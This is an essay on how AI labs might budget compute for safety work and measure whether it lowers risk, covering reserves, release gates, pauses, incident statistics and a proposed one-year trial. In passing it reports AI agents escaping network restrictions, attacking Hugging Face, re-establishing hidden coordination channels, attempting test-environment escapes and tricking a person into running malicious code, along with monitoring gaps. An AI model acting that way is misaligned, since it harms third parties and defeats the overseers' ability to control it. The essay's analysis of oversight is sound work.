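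OpenAI had no published reserve, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company increased the compute for understanding how its systems reason and act. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. Three years earlier, OpenAI publicly pledged compute to its Superalignment team, but the team couldn't get it. OpenAI appears to have moved more compute in response to a serious breach than it did under the pledge, though it hasn't published figures that would allow a direct comparison.

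Flexible spending can respond quickly, but in this case it responded after the harm. Money released after an incident also tends to go to the most recent problem. Mowshowitz, writing on the blog thezvi, welcomed OpenAI's new monitoring but warned against redirecting safety work to "whatever would have stopped the last issue". He considers monitoring a second line of defence and alignment the central problem. A lab could partly guard against this focus on the latest problem by requiring that, say, a third of any compute released after an incident go to finding out why the model misbehaved.

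A reserve also gives managers a reason to avoid declaring an incident. The rule should let the head of safety or an outside evaluator release a first portion of the reserve without the consent of whoever is using the chips.

### Gates whose cost is whatever compliance takes

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company promises to have sufficient safeguards even during development. The framework doesn't reserve a fixed share of the budget for safety. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document.

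The main attraction of a gate is that it makes something the company wants depend on safety work. Under a fixed share, a delayed safety project mostly hurts the safety team. If a training run can't start until the safeguards work, the head of capability research also wants the safety project to succeed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI tightened security requirements for its research, and many projects had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects first, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

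#### What OpenAI's pauses and monitoring cost

OpenAI said in that August post that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total.

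OpenAI published an estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the models it monitors. This figure is easy to confuse with the 20 percent that OpenAI pledged in 2023. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, an article on the technology news site TNW, notes that the company didn't disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. Monitoring would use another 2 percent of the total if the monitored work uses 10 percent, and another 8 percent if it uses 40 percent.

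A fixed share would have worked badly for this expense. A lab required to spend at least 5 percent on all safety work could have met that minimum with monitoring alone in the second case and stopped its alignment research. A lab capped at 5 percent couldn't have paid for the monitoring. OpenAI told reporters that it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers, so it has a reason to make monitoring cheaper. That is good if the cheaper version catches as much, which the company would need to test.

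#### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can make a gate more precise by listing the assumptions that have to hold. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed this was impossible. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

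The pause ended on October 1. Nobody had to decide in advance what share of compute the problem deserved. OpenAI spent what the repair and tests required and gave up the value of the work it stopped. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

A gate can require any amount of safety work, which is also its main weakness. A company that planned to spend 5 percent on safety might find that a proper safety case would take six months and a quarter of its compute. It could then do the work or weaken the test. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of leaders makes a recommendation on whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's leadership can reject it, with oversight from a board committee. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" gives the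 leadership a lot of discretion in that decision.

A gate can also let a dangerous model through because nobody thought of the right test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on long tasks. Staff using it saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A gate doesn't fund research into problems that no current test covers, so a lab that relied only on gates would probably keep discovering such problems after deployment.

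#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic at first saw no need to follow OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require a pause. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also held back general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

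Both the August position and the November delay could have been right at the time, if the next model was more dangerous or Anthropic had learned more about its own weaknesses. But outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic itself chose when to delay and for how long.

A pause can free a lot of compute. If the delayed run would have used 30 percent of a lab's chips, a six-week delay frees about 3.5 percent of a year's compute. This is close to the 3.6 percent of compute that Anthropic may have been spending on safety in July. But the freed chips won't necessarily go to safety, and smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the delay.

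The delay may also postpone dangerous capabilities by less than its own length. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days. This is a model's forecast, but it is a useful warning against judging a pause by its length. TNW reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks a slowdown should give a lab enough time to meet a safety standard rather than last for a fixed period.

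The industry would need to agree on such a standard first. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that shared safety standards don't yet exist. Until they do, each company sets its own, and a company with a lax standard can overtake a rival that stops to do safety work.

### Combining the arrangements

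A lab can combine these arrangements. A constant floor suits long research projects because the team can plan around it. The lab could set that floor at the amount of compute its researchers can use well now. A separate budget for monitoring should grow with the use and capability of the models. A reserve can pay for the first weeks after an incident. A gate can stop training or release when the remaining danger is too high, whatever the lab has already spent.

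The floor matters most when nothing has gone wrong recently. Then no incident triggers the release of the reserve, the models pass the existing tests, and a committee under commercial pressure has little reason to choose safety. Companies keep separate budgets for radical product research for the same reason. A modest floor also wastes little, as long as the safety team can lend out spare chips and claim the same amount back later. A very high floor is harder to justify until the lab has enough reviewers and experiments to use it.

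| Arrangement | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case allocation | Leaders want more safety work, and needs change from month to month | Urgent product work wins every review |
| Constant share | Research takes years, and the team can use a steady amount | It provides too little in a crisis, or more than the team can use |
| Share that starts high and falls | The team is ready to expand, and early findings will still apply to later models | The compute arrives before the people, or the cut comes just as safety research becomes most productive |
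| Share that rises at milestones | Costs such as monitoring and security grow with capability | The company disputes the test score, or danger appears before the milestone |
| Reserve released by incidents | Serious problems are occasional and easy to recognise | It pays only after the harm, and managers avoid declaring incidents |
| Gate or safety case | A test or argument can show whether a model is safe enough, and someone independent can refuse permission | The company weakens the test, or the test misses a new kind of failure |
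| Pause of fixed length | A lab needs time at once for a known repair | Work resumes on schedule whether or not the repair succeeded |

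## Testing whether the share reduces risk

An audit can establish whether a safety team received its compute and spent it on safety, but it is harder to find out whether the work made anyone safer. The most obvious measure, the number of serious accidents, would take more than a decade to show whether it did.

### Why counting severe accidents fails

Suppose a lab averages four serious incidents a year and adopts a safety share that halves the rate to two. If the incidents are independent of one another, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, and there is a 27 percent probability that the year after the change will have at least as many incidents as the year before.

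Cundill and Alexander (2015), in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, give formulas for how much data such a comparison needs. With equal periods before and after, one version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (\mu_0 + \mu_1)}{(\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of years on each side, and *μ*<sub>0</sub> and *μ*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly rates before and after. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance of announcing a change when there was none, and the 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance (the "power") of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall from four to two,

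$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 6}{4} \approx 11.8 \text{ years}.$$

A version that uses logarithms gives just over 12 years. So the lab would need about 12 years of data before the change and another 12 after it, with the same definition of an incident throughout. For events a hundred times as common, falling from 400 a year to 200, the formula gives 0.118 years, or about six weeks.

Six weeks is too short if events come in clusters. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which a lab could count as one event or as 700. Cundill and Alexander's formula for clustered counts gives about nine months instead of six weeks if the standard deviation of the weekly count is about as large as its average.

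Common events also need to be measured as rates. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour, most with no known harm in the real world. Some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. In one such test, where the task was impossible without escaping the test environment, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. A lab that did 300,000 runs at that rate would record 4,500 attempts. If it did 600,000 runs the next year and the rate fell to 1 percent, it would record 6,000 attempts, a third more, even though the rate had fallen by a third. Detecting a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 percent takes only about 3,100 runs in each group being compared.

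Legal definitions can also distort incident counts. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack. An official count based on that law could therefore have missed the best-known incident of the year. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting. If the state adopts it, reported incidents will probably rise whether or not AI has become more dangerous.

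### Leading and lagging indicators

Oil refineries and chemical plants have the same difficulty, since a plant can run for decades without a major explosion. After the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board found that BP and the rest of the industry had been tracking the wrong measures. The board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) recounts that they typically tracked ordinary workplace injuries, such as slips and falls, which are a poor guide to whether a tower is about to overflow.

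*Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2006, describes a better method, in which a company chooses two kinds of measure for each important safeguard. A lagging indicator shows that the safeguard has failed to achieve its intended result, for example the number of critical parts that broke from wear. A leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are doing the necessary work, for example the percentage of critical equipment inspected on schedule.

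For a lab's monitoring system, the lagging indicator could be the number of serious unauthorised actions that the monitor missed and someone discovered later. The leading indicator could be the percentage of agent runs with the monitor switched on. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that OpenAI's monitors of its models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Checking the percentage of monitored runs each week could have exposed that gap before any agent escaped.

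The two indicators are most informative when they disagree. If the leading indicator looks good but failures continue, the safeguard probably doesn't work. If the leading indicator looks bad but there are no failures, the guidance suggests the company is probably measuring the wrong activity. A lab should be slower to draw the second conclusion, because a year without a serious incident may just be luck.

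In the United States, the Texas City investigation led to API Recommended Practice 754, a standard first published in 2010 that sorts indicators into four tiers. *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (Keim, 2012) explains the tiers with examples. The last column of the table lists possible counterparts for an AI lab.

| Tier | At a refinery | At an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences | Agents break into another company's systems |
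| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | An agent reaches the internet without permission but does no harm |
| 3 | A safety system has to step in | A monitor blocks an attempted escape |
| 4 | Staff complete safety repairs and training on time | Staff complete safety repairs and tests on time |

Companies report the top two tiers publicly and use the other two mainly inside each plant. To compare sites of different sizes, they multiply the number of events by 200,000 and divide by the hours worked, which gives events per 100 workers per year. A lab could report events per million hours of agent activity. The American Petroleum Institute also asks for a consistent definition, enough data and a fairly stable group of reporting companies in its *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2021).

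The standard is still in use, and the American Petroleum Institute's *API Publishes Fourth Edition of Process Safety Performance Indicators Standard* (2026) announced a revision in August. But the Chemical Safety Board noted that the committee behind the standard had no members from regulators, local communities or environmental groups. AI companies that wrote their own indicators without outsiders would be tempted to choose flattering ones.

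### Four measures for a lab

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests a similar division for AI, separating "key risk indicators", which are measurable stand-ins for the level of risk, from "key control indicators" for safeguards. A lab that wants to judge a safety share could use the following four indicators.

**Time to fix known failures.** Labs should measure this from when anyone at the lab learns of a failure until an independent tester can no longer reproduce it. Measuring until engineers close the ticket is much less reliable. In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt a crashed internal service, which happened to erase the message board its agents had been using to coordinate. Three days later, the agents had found another way to communicate. Labs should also publish the age of every unresolved failure, because the average time for completed repairs leaves these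 out. If a lab fixes nine failures in five days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days, that average is still five days.

The **share of deployments evaluated before use** depends on what the lab counts as a deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. Suppose a lab tests all 10 models it releases to customers but only 6 of the 30 it uses internally. It could report 100 percent if it counts only external deployments, or 40 percent if it counts both. Training may also belong in the count, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Even an accurate figure of 100 percent can mislead if some tests took only an afternoon, because the share doesn't measure how thorough the tests were.

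**Findings by outside testers.** Outside testers can find problems that a lab has missed or would rather not report. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that one attempt involved tricking a person into running malicious code. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. More testers will usually find more problems, and a fall in findings may only mean that the lab has restricted their access. The lab should therefore report serious findings per tester-day and describe what the testers could see.

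Counting **decisions changed by safety evidence** comes closest to measuring lower risk, because a finding reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. The public doesn't know when or why these delays happened. A lab could inflate its number of delays by planning unrealistic release dates and then postponing them, while a lab that fixes problems early may have few delays to report. The record should also include warnings that changed nothing. On June 27, for example, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the test that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required".

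### Comparing with and without the share

These measures may improve for reasons other than the share. Four study designs can help isolate the share's effect, and each suits a different decision-maker.

A before-and-after study with a fixed definition is the easiest test for a single lab to run. It shows whether the measures changed when the share began, but a new model, better tools or a stricter manager could have caused the same change. Labs are also likely to adopt a share after an unusually bad period, so regression to the mean could make the share look more effective than it is, as happens with rebuilt road junctions. Frequent measurements help to show whether an improvement began before the share did. In one of the simulated examples in *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses*, power rose from 13 percent with 24 time points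 to 90 percent with 64. Over two years, a lab would get 24 points from monthly figures or 104 from weekly ones.

A regulator can estimate the share's effect by comparing companies with and without one. Suppose the typical repair time falls from 40 to 25 days at companies with a share and from 38 to 30 days at companies without one. The 7-day difference between the two falls is a better estimate of the share's effect than the full 15 days. But companies that volunteer for a share are probably more careful to begin with, there are only a handful of frontier developers, and published safety research also helps the companies without a share. A regulator could reduce the bias from volunteering by randomly choosing half the companies to start six months before the rest. If a law such as SB 27 applies to every company on the same day, there will be no comparison group, as happened with the American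 highway programme.

A single lab can apply the same idea by staggering the introduction of safety reserves. A lab with 12 product teams could give reserves to three more teams each quarter, in random order. In the second quarter, six teams would have a reserve and six would be waiting, and a new model or company-wide security rule would affect both groups. Comparing the groups can show whether reserves help product teams fix failures and complete tests. The comparison will understate the benefit if the waiting teams use tools that the early teams built, and overstate it if managers let the most eager teams go first. It also can't evaluate a central team whose research is meant to help everyone.

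For that central research, the lab can randomly allocate extra compute among safety projects. Reviewers approve the clearly excellent proposals, reject the poor ones and draw lots among those too close to rank. The lottery's winners and losers should be similar on average, so a later difference in their results is good evidence of what the extra compute achieved. A research funder could do the same with grant applications. The lottery covers only projects that reviewers can't separate, and the lab doesn't have enough compute for all of them, but some researchers will object to leaving safety work to chance.

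The lottery's main practical problem is sample size. If 60 percent of winners and 30 percent of losers would produce a useful result, the lab needs about 40 projects in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 10 in each group, the chance is only about 29 percent. Losing teams may also borrow compute from colleagues, which shrinks the difference. And because a lottery measures the value of adding compute to borderline projects, it provides little evidence about the value of the best ones and no direct evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

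### A one-year evaluation plan

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench policies that don't work, but waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. A trial with agreed conditions for ending it is a reasonable response. The plan below is for a lab that has been using 6 percent of its compute for safety and wants to try a floor of 10 percent. Its thresholds are suggestions.

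Before the trial, a board committee writes down the definition of safety work, the measures and the decision rules, and an outside evaluator publishes a dated copy. The safety team can comment but doesn't set the thresholds. The Health and Safety Executive likewise wants managers rather than the person responsible for an activity to decide how much slippage is acceptable.

In months 1 to 3, the lab records its safety compute and the four measures every week, and the evaluator runs several thousand private tests on the current model. The floor takes effect in month 4. Between then and month 9, the safety team funds its strongest projects as usual and enters 80 smaller requests of similar merit in a lottery. Forty get extra compute immediately, and the other 40 keep their existing compute.

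Twelve weeks after each draw, outside reviewers decide whether each project has found a serious new failure or produced a safeguard that passes an independent test. Nobody tells them which projects won the draw. In month 12, the auditor checks the compute figures, the evaluator repeats the private tests on the newest model, and the committee applies the first rule in the table that fits.

| Result | Decision |
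|---|---|
| The safety team received less than 90 percent of its reserved compute | **Redesign** how the compute reaches the team, then repeat the trial |
| Safety compute rose by less than 2 percentage points under the original definition | **Redesign** the definition and the protection for other safety work |
| Winners produced no more accepted results than losers | **End** the 10 percent floor |
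| Winners produced at least nine more accepted results, and managers acted on at least half of the winners' results | **Enlarge** the share to 12 percent |
| Winners produced at least nine more, but managers acted on fewer than half | **Redesign** the rule so that the safety chief can delay a release, and keep 10 percent |
| Anything else | Keep 10 percent and run the lottery for another year |

If extra compute raises the chance of a useful result from 30 to 60 percent, the winners have about an 80 percent chance of reaching the nine-result lead. If it makes no difference, they have about a 2 percent chance. The rule for ending the floor is less reliable. In the first year, it would end a useless increase only a little more than half the time. About a fifth of the time, it would wrongly end an increase that raised the chance of a useful result from 30 to 40 percent. A board that worries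 more about ending a useful increase than about keeping a useless one could require the same result two years in a row.

If the 10 percent floor ended, monitoring, security and release gates would keep their own budgets, and the board could leave a 6 percent floor in place as insurance against cuts. If the newest model fails the evaluator's private tests much more often than the old one, the lab should hold it back regardless of the lottery results. A serious incident during the year should lead to an investigation and the release of any emergency reserve, but it shouldn't decide the trial, because a difference of one incident could easily be due to chance.
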